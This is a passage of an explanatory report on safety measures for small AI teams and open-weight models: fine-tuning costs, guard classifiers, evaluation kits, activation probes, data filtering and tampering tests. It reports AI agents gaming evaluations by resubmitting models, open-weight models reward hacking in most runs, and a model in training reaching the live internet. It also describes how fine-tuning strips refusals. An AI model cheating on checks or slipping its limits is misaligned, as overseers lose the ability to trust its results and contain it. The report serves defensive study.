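The groups used different harmful prompts, so their figures for unsafe answers are not comparable. The GPQA scores started close together but ended more than 20 points apart, most likely because of the data. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning in STAR-1, and the model trained on it had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, so the safety examples resembled what it already produced. Huang and colleagues suggest the same reason for the small loss with SafeChain, which also came from a DeepSeek model. But they also used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) five times as high as Wang and colleagues did, and that alone could have caused some of the loss.

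Researchers have proposed several ways to reduce the tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that freezes the weights that matter most for reasoning and updates the rest to teach the model to refuse. *SAVeR²* first teaches the model to reason about safety, then selects training examples of moderate difficulty and applies reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that earlier attempts usually left a slight loss. Most small teams could probably tolerate a loss the size of STAR-1's, but one as large as the loss from short refusals would give them a good reason to skip safety training.

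### What the computing costs

Engineers commonly estimate the number of arithmetic operations needed for training as 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Take a model with 8 billion parameters and a dataset of 1,000 examples, each 600 tokens long. If the training goes through the dataset five times, the model processes 3 million tokens:

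6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations

A data-centre GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in six minutes. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, that costs 30 cents. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot AI's pretraining of Kimi K2.5 took about 40 million times as many operations.

Actual runs take longer. Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on STAR-1 in 45 minutes on eight A5000 workstation cards, or six GPU-hours. That is sixty times the estimate, probably because these cards are much slower, the reasoning examples are long, and splitting a model across eight cards wastes time. At $3 per GPU-hour, the run would still cost only $18. Huang and colleagues trained their much larger model on short refusals in ten minutes on eight H200 data-centre GPUs.

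DPO takes more computation per example than supervised fine-tuning because the model trains on two answers instead of one, and the frozen copy has to score both. If all the answers are equally long, DPO takes 16 operations per parameter for every six in supervised fine-tuning, or about 2.7 times as many. The example above would still cost less than a dollar.

Memory can be a bigger obstacle than time. Huang et al. needed 414 gigabytes of GPU memory, many times what a gaming card has, to adjust every weight in their 32-billion-parameter model. Bianchi et al. and Maiya et al. avoided most of this memory use with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. A hobbyist can fine-tune a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters this way, but not one as large as Kimi K3.

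### What the computing bill leaves out

The estimate covers one successful run on existing data. Wang and colleagues generated answers to 41,000 prompts and kept only 1,000 good examples. Others can download the dataset for non-commercial research, but a start-up may have to make its own.

A small team also needs to know which data suit its model. Removing the chains of thought from STAR-1 cut the safety of reasoning models by 18.5 percentage points on average. Wang and colleagues found the opposite for ordinary chat models, which were safer when trained on the answers alone. If a volunteer picked the wrong version, training would finish normally but produce a noticeably worse model.

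Testing can take more computing than training. Wang and colleagues tested each model on about 1,000 safety prompts and 13,000 reasoning questions. If an 8-billion-parameter model wrote 1,000 tokens in reply to each, at two operations per parameter per token, the test would need about 2.2 × 10¹⁷ operations, about 1.5 times as many as the training run in the example. A smaller test needs less computing but gives noisier results. One of the reasoning benchmarks has only 30 problems, so two extra mistakes lower the score by nearly seven points.

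### Can AI agents supply the expertise?

AI agents can now do a good part of the work of choosing and running a method. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten faults in small open-weight models, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). The models had roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, about the size a small team would use.

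For each fault, four agents surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read the survey and a shared table of results, proposed a training method, wrote the code, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200 GPU. A separate program scored the result on three to five safety benchmarks and rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or train on benchmark questions, and another AI system read their code to enforce this.

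Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed, so a model that rose from 60 to 90 per cent on a benchmark would have closed three quarters of the gap. According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the model trained with the leading method also outscored the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times larger, and the improvement held.

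Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in the field, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen's team acknowledges that the comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. That imbalance may matter little to a small start-up, which can't hire 28 safety researchers.

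An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents for 48 hours would cost up to $960. About 150 half-hour training runs add 75 GPU-hours, or $225 at the rental price assumed above. Excluding scoring and monitoring, the total is nearly $1,200 per fault, about what Chen and colleagues paid for eight hours of one researcher's time.

The agents depended heavily on published research. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their proposals built on one published technique, and on power-seeking, 95 per cent used preference training, mostly DPO. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey in a test on sycophancy, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent, though this was a single run. If that result holds up, a small team can benefit from papers that only its agents read.

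Chen and colleagues published their code and benchmarks, and Anthropic invites others to use them on their own models. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) had already released another agent for safety fine-tuning in March, with their paper *A3*. Small teams can therefore start from working systems. However, the agents in the August study ran on a closed model, so a team that copied the set-up would depend on Anthropic's prices and permission.

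People still had to choose and validate the benchmarks. When the agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others, so a team that used too few benchmarks could easily end up with a good score and an unsafe model. The agents also sometimes cheated. Chen and colleagues caught this in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in most of these the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. A team that ran the agents without monitoring them might not notice the cheating.

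Some dangers have no good benchmark, perhaps because the behaviour is rare or new. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents can produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither they nor their supervisors detect when the research task has results that people struggle to judge. The paper mainly concerns research on aligning future, more capable systems, but a three-person company with no safety specialist would struggle to catch such errors in its own model.

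## Which ready-made safety tools can a small team add?

A small team can also add safety tools around a model without changing its weights. A guard classifier can block harmful prompts and answers, an evaluation kit can test the model before customers use it, and a monitor can check for problems while the model runs. Many of these tools are free, but someone on the team still has to set them up and deal with whatever they flag.

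### Guards with fixed categories

A guard classifier checks each prompt before the main model answers, and can also check the answer. The developer's own code handles flagged messages, for example by blocking them, showing a warning or sending them to a person.

Older guard classifiers have their categories built in. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe according to a policy, then train the classifier to reproduce the labels. The classifier sees only the examples, not the policy itself. It runs quickly and cheaply, but it has to be retrained whenever the developer changes a rule.

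Few small teams have thousands of labelled examples, so most have to accept the categories that the guard's maker chose, which may not suit their needs. A video game forum might want to remove posts about cheating, which a general-purpose guard would allow. At a charity that counsels drug users, the guard may block ordinary conversations.

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, released in September 2025, labels text "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", and developers can decide whether to block the controversial text. It covers 119 languages and dialects, so it is useful if many users don't write in English. IBM's Granite Guardian can check whether an answer agrees with the documents it is supposed to draw on, which may matter more to a company with a customer-service chatbot than catching rude language.

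### Guards that follow a written policy

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that take the developer's written policy as input along with the message to be checked. The developer can change a rule by editing the policy text. The model writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, so if a verdict looks wrong, the reasoning may show which sentence of the policy led to it.

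In one of OpenAI's internal tests, a model had to apply several policies to the same message and was marked correct only if it got all of them right. Both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard did better than the reasoning version of GPT-5. OpenAI supplied the correct labels, so the result may partly reflect how well gpt-oss-safeguard had learned OpenAI's own judgment. Both versions did slightly worse than the same GPT-5 model on ToxicChat, a public benchmark built from users' queries to an open-source chatbot.

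OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still be more accurate than a reasoning model, and that reasoning takes time and computing power. In some of its recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16 per cent of total computing power. To reduce this, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out messages on a subject such as biology, and a reasoning model checks only those. A small team could do the same with two free guards.

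Small teams can also get help writing the policy. One source of help is ROOST, which Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* describes as a $27 million non-profit building open-source safety tools. ROOST helped OpenAI test the models and set up a community where developers share results. The two organisations also wrote OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, which covers how to word a policy and how long to make it. In March 2026 OpenAI added finished policies for protecting teenagers, announced in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). A start-up with no policy specialist can begin with these and edit them.

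Mistral's Shieldstral, from August 2026, avoids most of the delay. The developer gives it a message and a yes-or-no question, such as whether the message encourages self-harm, and it returns a single score with no written reasoning. The team chooses the score at which to block a message, so a children's app can be stricter than a crime-fiction site. But a team with ten rules has to run ten checks or combine several rules into one question.

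According to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), Shieldstral moderates text as well as guard models up to seven times its size and runs on a single GPU with 16 gigabytes of memory. Mistral does not offer it as an online service, so the team has to host it (*Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*). A compressed copy for Apple computers, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B INT8*, needs about 5.7 gigabytes.

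| Guard | Parameters | What it can check | Source of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | Text | Built-in categories |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 8 billion | Text | Built-in risks, or the developer's own criteria |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 or 120 billion | Text | The developer's written policy |
| Shieldstral | 3.8 billion | Text and images | The developer's yes-or-no question |

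All four have an Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification. The accuracy claims for gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral come from their makers, who chose the tests, so those claims are a weak basis for choosing between the two. A team would probably learn more by labelling a few hundred of its own users' messages and testing both tools on them.

The computing for a small guard model costs very little. At two operations per parameter per token, Shieldstral needs about 7.6 × 10¹² operations to read 1,000 tokens. The data-centre GPU in the earlier training estimate would do this in about 0.02 seconds, so a million such checks would cost about $16 at the same $3 an hour. Real costs would be higher, mainly because a rented GPU costs the same when no messages arrive. Renting it day and night costs about $2,200 a month, so a cheaper card would suit a service with few users better.

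### Evaluation kits

A team also needs to know how the whole system behaves before customers use it. Inspect, AISI's free framework, divides every test into a dataset of tasks, a procedure for giving them to the model, and a scorer. AISI and others have published many tests in this format. A team can run them all in much the same way, so it should have to make fewer of the repairs that individual benchmarks often need.

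A model that scores well on a safety test may still answer some harmful prompts. If it refuses all 300 harmful prompts in a test, the team can be 95 per cent confident only that it would comply with fewer than about one in 100 similar prompts (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A service that received 10,000 such prompts might answer up to 100 of them. Attackers also look for prompts unlike the ones in public tests.

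Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, can find problems that a fixed list of prompts would miss. A team using it describes a situation in a few sentences, such as the model finding signs of fraud while keeping a company's accounts. An auditor model then plays the user over many turns and makes up the results of any tools the tested model tries to use. Another model reads the transcript and scores it for behaviour such as deception.

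A modest run of this kind is affordable, at about $40 for a hundred conversations plus the cost of running the tested model. This estimate assumes that each conversation has 20 turns of 500 tokens and that the auditor writes half of the text. Because the auditor rereads the conversation before every turn, it reads about 95,000 tokens per conversation. At assumed prices of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, the auditor costs about 36 cents per conversation and the scoring another 4. After the run, someone should read the worst transcripts, because the scoring model makes mistakes.

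The results also depend on how the team runs the model. In an unreviewed one-person audit of Kimi K3, Agarwal (2026) compared the model on its developer's own service, with reasoning on and the provider's filter active, to a copy on another company's servers, with reasoning off and no filter. The results differed materially. Because the set-ups differed in several ways at once, it is unclear from this comparison which difference mattered most. Still, a team has good reason to test the exact system it plans to offer, including the guard, instead of relying on somebody else's score for the same weights.

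### Monitors that read a model's internal activity

Guards and evaluation kits usually work from a model's inputs and outputs, while an activation probe uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains the idea with an imaginary model of three neurons. A researcher gives the model many texts about cats and averages the activations, getting, say, (0.8, 0, 0.35). A simple probe scores a new text by multiplying the text's activations by the matching averages and adding the results. Activations of (0.7, 0.1, 0.3) score 0.8 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.1 + 0.35 × 0.3 ≈ 0.67, while (0.1, 0.9, 0) score only 0.08, so the first text is more likely to be about cats. Real probes use far more numbers, and researchers often subtract the average activations for texts on other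 subjects first.

The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* describes its probes as about a million times more efficient than a language model monitor. Google already uses probes to detect misuse of its closed model Gemini, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Anyone with an open-weight model can do the same. But a team that switches models usually has to rebuild its probes, as with other interpretability tools.

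Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability software, has used probes to detect reward hacking, which means cheating to get a good score on a task. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports cheating in 50 to 96 per cent of runs when three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, attempted three common agent benchmarks. In some runs, the models copied a remembered solution despite instructions to solve the problem from scratch.

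Goodfire's researchers found the relevant pattern of activity by comparing averages over simple, artificial code examples. They report that the resulting probes caught cheating that a language model missed when it read the chain of thought. If others can repeat this, a small team that trains a model by reinforcement learning could use such probes to find and fix the tasks that reward cheating. But few small teams can run a model the size of Kimi K3, so most would have to build and test the probes on a smaller one.

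Probes can also react to the wrong thing. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions*, a probe for high-stakes situations flagged somebody who had taken a food delivery through an emergency exit, while jokes about serious subjects lowered its score.

### False alarms and who reads them

Even a fairly accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 per cent of a hosting firm's 10,000 sessions involve misuse, and its monitor catches 94 per cent of those but wrongly flags 8.7 per cent of the rest.

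| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad sessions | 94 | 6 | 100 |
| Good sessions | 861 | 9,039 | 9,900 |
| All sessions | 955 | 9,045 | 10,000 |

Only 94 of the 955 flags are right, or about one in ten. Good sessions outnumber bad ones by 99 to one, so even a fairly low false-alarm rate of 8.7 per cent produces far more wrong flags than right ones. To make half the flags right while catching as many bad sessions, the firm would have to cut that rate to just under 1 per cent.

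The same monitor would be much more useful where bad behaviour is common. If half the sessions were bad, the low end of Goodfire's figures for cheating, about 92 per cent of its flags would be correct. A small team may therefore find a probe more useful for training a model than for detecting rare criminal use by customers.

Reading the 955 flags at three minutes each would take one person about 48 hours. If the firm has 10,000 sessions a week, that is more than a full-time job, and a three-person start-up has no one to spare for it.

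Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes an OpenAI system in which probes flag suspicious activity, other models examine it, and human responders get an alert if they may need to step in. When a model in training reached the live internet in September 2026, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later. A small team could install similar software, but it probably wouldn't have anyone awake to review an alert at night.

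Adding a slower model to check the probe's flags would help. If it kept nine in ten of the real flags and dismissed nine in ten of the false ones, 85 real and 86 false flags would remain, which would take between eight and nine hours to read. The firm would miss 15 bad sessions instead of six. This calculation optimistically assumes that the two monitors make different mistakes, but the papers on high-stakes interactions and on Gemini both found that combining probes with a language model worked well. The slower model also has to read less than a tenth of the traffic.

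If nobody can read even the remaining flags, the team has to automate the response. A mild response, such as refusing the flagged request, makes more sense than banning every flagged customer, which would punish many innocent people.

### What the free tools still lack

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports the findings of the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, which Mozilla and Columbia University hosted in San Francisco in November 2024. More than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists attended. They generally favoured open AI, so their complaints about open tools are more credible than a competitor's would be.

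They found too few safety benchmarks for languages other than English and for models that handle images or sound. They also found only limited defences for agents, which are models that act on a computer by running commands or opening web pages. Prompt injection and attacks that combine several steps were particular concerns. People in the communities most affected by AI harms had little say in how the tools worked.

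François and colleagues also report that different groups had built tools that did the same job but did not work together, so using them took more time and money. This affects developers who use open models most, because closed models usually come with some filters.

Some newer tools address the problem with agents. Sage, the subject of Help Net Security's *Open-source tool Sage puts a security layer between AI agents* (2026), checks each command, web address and file change for known malicious sites, dangerous patterns and suspicious software packages before an agent can proceed. Researchers at Gen, the security company whose reputation service Sage uses, found malicious instructions in nearly 15 per cent of the add-on skills they observed for the agent OpenClaw. But Sage probably won't stop an agent if a planted instruction tricks it into an ordinary-looking action, such as emailing a customer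 list to the wrong person.

Beacon, from the start-up Asymptote Labs, records what coding agents do and puts the records from different products into one format. It is free, and a team can run it entirely on its own machines. In Help Net Security's *Agent Beacon* (2026), Asymptote Labs' chief executive, Justin D'Souza, says there is not yet an agreed standard for writing rules that detect suspicious agent behaviour. Until there is one, a small team will have a log of what its agents did but will have to work out for itself what to look for.

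A partnership announced in September 2026 may produce more tools. Base Labs, the research arm of the hosting company Baseten, joined Hugging Face and Goodfire to develop and publish methods for training, testing and monitoring safe open-weight models. TecnoAndroid reports the partners' aims but no finished tool. The partners' work covers several of a small team's needs, since Baseten runs models for customers, Hugging Face distributes them, and Goodfire builds probes.

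### Anyone with the weights can leave the tools off

Added safeguards matter most for the strongest open-weight models. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or potentially dangerous biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The US standards agency NIST reports that in British and American government tests, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop cyber exploits. A hosting firm that offers either model can add its own guard and monitor.

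Someone who downloads the weights can leave these tools out, so the developer would have to build safeguards into the weights before release to affect a person who does not want them.

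## Can safeguards last in weights that anyone can change?

The usual safeguard inside the weights is refusal training, fine-tuning that a small team can do for a few dollars. People who have the weights can reverse it about as cheaply. Researchers have therefore tried to keep hazardous knowledge out of models, train models that resist later changes, and store the knowledge in parts of the model that a developer can delete before release.

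### Why refusals come off so easily

Refusal training mostly changes which requests a model answers, and the facts the model learned in pretraining stay in the weights. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, quote earlier researchers who described fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. A little further training can remove the wrapper, and it doesn't have to teach the model dangerous facts, because the model learned those in pretraining.

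For *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tampered with 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters in nine ways. They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how fully and convincingly the models complied. They excluded any result where the model lost more than a tenth of its score on a general test, since a model that complies but no longer works well is little use for causing harm. For every model, at least one kind of tampering pushed the harmfulness score above 0.74. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI had already brought the refusal rate of the company's own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, close to zero on unsafe prompts while keeping its general abilities.

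Developers sometimes weaken a model's refusals by accident when they fine-tune it on entirely harmless data, as well as when they train it to reason. A start-up that trains a model on its own product manuals may make it less safe without noticing. The start-up should repeat its safety tests after every round of training, even if nothing in the new data looks risky.

### Leaving the knowledge out

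Pretraining data filtering removes hazardous documents before training starts, so that the model never learns the facts in them and cannot reveal them. O'Brien and colleagues at the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, AISI and Oxford tested this on biology. They pretrained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on 550 billion tokens of text, using the full dataset for some and a filtered version for others. The filter targeted "proxy" knowledge, meaning facts that are fairly harmless in themselves but close to what a maker of biological weapons would need.

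The filter had two stages. In the first, a program searched each document for terms from a list that a language model had compiled from about 24,000 biology documents. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92 per cent of the pretraining set, were kept without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier, which O'Brien and colleagues had trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, estimated how likely each remaining document was to contain the target knowledge. Because the classifier processed less than a tenth of the text, it used only an estimated 0.83 per cent of the computation needed to train the model.

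The strictest version removed every document that the keyword search flagged, without using the classifier, so it must have removed a lot of ordinary biology. A milder version used the classifier in the last phase of training, which reduced the share of documents removed in that phase from 9.36 to 4.96 per cent.

It was hard to measure how little of this knowledge a model had, because always picking the longest of the four options scored 46 per cent on the standard multiple-choice test. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second, harder version in which the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others. Filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version and showed no apparent loss on unrelated subjects.

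The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back. They trained the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant biology text over 10,000 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. O'Brien and colleagues report that the models remained substantially resistant throughout, lasting more than ten times as long as models with defences added after pretraining. Further training on harmless encyclopaedia text did not restore the knowledge, though it quickly disabled one of the leading added defences. The result with harmless text may matter more to most downstream developers, who fine-tune models for ordinary reasons and want the safeguards to survive.

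O'Brien and colleagues admit that ten thousand steps is still not a large barrier. The attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre GPUs, or roughly $100 at the $3 per GPU-hour assumed earlier. They think good training data may be harder to get than computing power, because the harmless biology dataset and its tests cost their makers over $200,000. A dangerous dataset would presumably take rarer expertise. But nobody has measured how much of an obstacle this is, and a state-backed laboratory might already have the data.

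A more basic weakness of filtering is that a model can still use hazardous information it did not learn in training if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with the help of a language model, and the filtered models answered them well when given a scientific abstract containing the answer to each. An added defence called circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal activity on hazardous subjects, prevented this. But no defence they tested worked when the researchers combined the supplied text with further training.

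How much this matters depends on how much the model helps a reader beyond the text itself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find a hazardous paper can read it without a model. But a novice may not understand the paper, and a model that explains it could help a good deal. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) suggest that a model ignorant of a field may also be worse at searching its literature, as human novices are. To their knowledge, nobody had tested this directly in large models. If they are right, filtering would still slow down an agent with web access, though less than it would slow a model working from memory.

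### Which hazards filtering suits

Filtering seems to work well for precise technical knowledge but poorly for general bad behaviour. Other researchers who filtered toxic text from pretraining data found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training than unfiltered ones. One plausible reason, suggested by O'Brien and colleagues, is that insulting somebody takes no special knowledge, so a model can learn to do it from ordinary text, while the details of a laboratory technique appear in relatively few documents. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between complex harms, such as help with weapons, and simpler ones, such as offensive text.

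Casper and colleagues add that filtering out a whole scientific domain has worked better than filtering out a niche topic. They leave cybersecurity as an open question, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Removing everything useful for breaking into software would probably also remove much of what makes a model good at securing it. Few companies would want to try, because coding is one of the main things they sell. This gap is serious because cyberattacks are an area where models such as GLM-5.3 already look dangerous.

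A finer filter might reduce the collateral damage. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, because an otherwise harmless page can contain a few hazardous sentences. Even short passages can teach a model something. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from phrases scattered through English documents. Rathi and Radford tried to remove medicine, as a stand-in for dangerous subjects, while keeping the rest of biology. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, so the results are only weak evidence about real weapons.

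The largest model trained with medical tokens filtered out predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. When whole documents were removed instead, the figure was about one thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss on other subjects. As models grew, filtered ones improved at medical text much more slowly than unfiltered ones, so the gap between them widened. But they did still improve, so a very large filtered model might learn more than its developer intended.

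Rathi and Radford found that their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions more reliably than unfiltered ones did. Some researchers had worried that filtering would make refusal harder to teach, because a model might not recognise a dangerous question about a subject it didn't know. The result suggests that a developer can use both filtering and refusal training.

The result for gpt-oss looks less encouraging. OpenAI had filtered its pretraining data for hazardous biology and roughly halved several biology datasets. The closed model o4-mini, which has similar general capability, was trained without the same cut. Wallace and colleagues trained both models to stop refusing and compared them on biology. They did about equally well, so the cut had no substantial effect.

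This comparison is weak evidence against filtering as O'Brien and colleagues did it. If forty documents explain a technique, a model that reads twenty of them can still learn it. The two OpenAI models also differed in other ways, so the comparison could easily have missed a small effect. But it shows that a developer can truthfully report reducing its hazardous data even when the model's knowledge hasn't noticeably declined. Casper and colleagues complain that model documentation often leaves out how much data the developer removed, which makes such claims hard to judge.

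### Training a finished model to resist

Developers who start from finished weights can only try to suppress what the model has already learned. Unlearning methods train a model to do badly on a hazardous subject while keeping its other abilities. Tamper-resistant training tries to make such changes last, often by simulating attacks during training and adjusting the weights so that those attacks work less well.

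Researchers who invent these methods often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other people attacked the same kinds of defence, the best methods held for around several hundred steps and many failed within dozens. Some of this difference may come from the units, since a step usually covers several examples. For instance, 10,000 examples in batches of 16 would be only 625 steps. But the units cannot explain all of the difference, because Bengio and colleagues cite unlearning methods that other researchers reversed with fewer than 100 examples.

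A more important reason is probably that inventors test their defences against too few attacks. Casper and colleagues note that most methods train models against a narrow class of tampering, and that a model that resists one kind can fail against another. Even a change in the attacker's training settings can reverse the result. Hossain and colleagues tried to correct for this by testing many settings for each kind of tampering. Their 21 models included five versions of Llama 3 with added defences, whose weights the defences' inventors had published. All five failed, as did the other 16 models.

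Methods that resist tampering for longer tend to damage the model. Casper and colleagues found that resistance to repeated fine-tuning usually came with large losses in general knowledge and fluency. O'Brien and colleagues left one well-known method out of their comparison partly because of this damage and partly because it was expensive and delicate to run. A small team that tried it could spend more than its whole training budget and end up with a worse chatbot whose safeguards an attacker could still remove.

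These methods still have some use as a second layer. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to attacks that put worked examples in the prompt. A defence that fails only under further training may be quite useful on a service where customers can send text but cannot change the weights.

The 10,000-step result for filtering needs the same scepticism, since it also comes from the people who built the defence. Casper and O'Brien worked on both the filtering study and the review, and Casper also worked on *TamperBench*, so these papers are less independent than they look. Rathi and Radford provide some separate support: in models they trained themselves, they found filtering ten times as robust to further training as a leading unlearning method. But they were also testing their own filter, and a determined attack by outsiders on a filtered model would be much better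 evidence.

### Keeping the knowledge in removable parts

Filtering keeps hazardous knowledge from everyone, including vaccine developers. A company could train one model for the public and another for trusted laboratories, but it would have to pay for pretraining twice. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose a way to produce both models from a single run. Most of them work at the technology firm AE Studio, and two are at Anthropic.

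They add small modules to the model's layers, one set for each sensitive subject, and label the training text by subject. When the model trains on virology text, the virology modules are active and always learn from it, while the shared part of the model learns from it only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). Modules for other subjects stay off. Virology knowledge therefore collects mainly in the virology modules. During training on ordinary text, one subject's modules are sometimes active too, so that the shared part learns to work with or without them. A developer can then switch the virology modules on for trusted users, or delete them before publishing the weights.

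In the main experiment, an 800-million-parameter model was trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and 160 million on four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. With different modules removed, this one model performed much like five separately filtered models and took a fifth as much training. A little further training restored a deleted subject about as well as it taught that subject to a filtered model, whereas it mostly reversed the effects of an unlearning method.

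The modular model did better than filtering when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels and measured how well each model still predicted text on the subjects it was supposed to lack. The filtered models matched an ordinary model that had completed 85 per cent of its training, and the modular one matched an ordinary model at 60 per cent. Filtering lets unlabelled virology into the whole model, whereas in the modular model much of it seems to go into the modules once they have started to specialise. The 60 per cent figure probably overstates how much virology remains, because much of a small model's skill at predicting any text comes from general language.

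Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment with models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Removal worked better in larger models, as did ordinary filtering. But they trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes, and one of the 5-billion-parameter results did not fit the pattern of the others. Their attempt to restore the deleted knowledge used about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. They also have not tested whether the separation survives the training that turns a model into a chat assistant.

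A developer that plans to publish only one version can get a similar result from ordinary filtering, with less engineering. Modular training would suit a company that wants to publish safer weights and sell the full model to vetted customers. The company would have to guard the full model, because anyone who stole it would have the modules too.

### Testing the worst case before release

If users can remove refusals, a developer learns little about the risk of a release by testing only the version that refuses. In a tampering evaluation, the developer changes its own model before release, as an attacker might, and measures what the altered copy can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls such testing a crucial step for open-weight releases.

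OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software, specialist data and perhaps millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to pretrain a comparable model. They made altered copies for biology and cybersecurity, which OpenAI did not release, to see whether either would reach the level that OpenAI calls "High". In biology, this means giving novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat.

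On OpenAI's biology tests, the altered model scored below the company's closed model o3 on all but one, where it led by a point. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High". On tests by the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, the altered model was about level with o3 on average and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's R1, a leading open-weight rival. The extra training helped very little in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused the cyber tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and the altered model still scored below o3 on every test. None of the models completed a simulated network attack without hints.

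OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety advisory group concluded that the altered model did not reach "High" in either area. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology, because at least one existing model already came close on most tests. Wallace and colleagues had not altered the rival models, so those models could probably do more than the tests showed. This strengthens the case that the release added little risk.

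Risk can build up if every developer judges new models only against what is already available. Each model can be only slightly more dangerous than the last, yet after ten releases the public has one that nobody would have approved in a single step. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. OpenAI does this, at least in principle, by using a fixed threshold.

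Outside reviewers had some influence on the tests. The evaluation group METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including nine of the 12 the reviewers marked most urgent. Among other changes, it added a new test of laboratory troubleshooting and tried stronger software around the model. But OpenAI chose the reviewers and made the final decision.

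Any such test gives only a lower bound on what a skilled attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues had limited training data and fairly simple tools, and they did not try further pretraining on biology. Their results also don't cover stronger models released since. Still, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported a test of this kind before release, so gpt-oss is the best example available.

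### Who can use each defence

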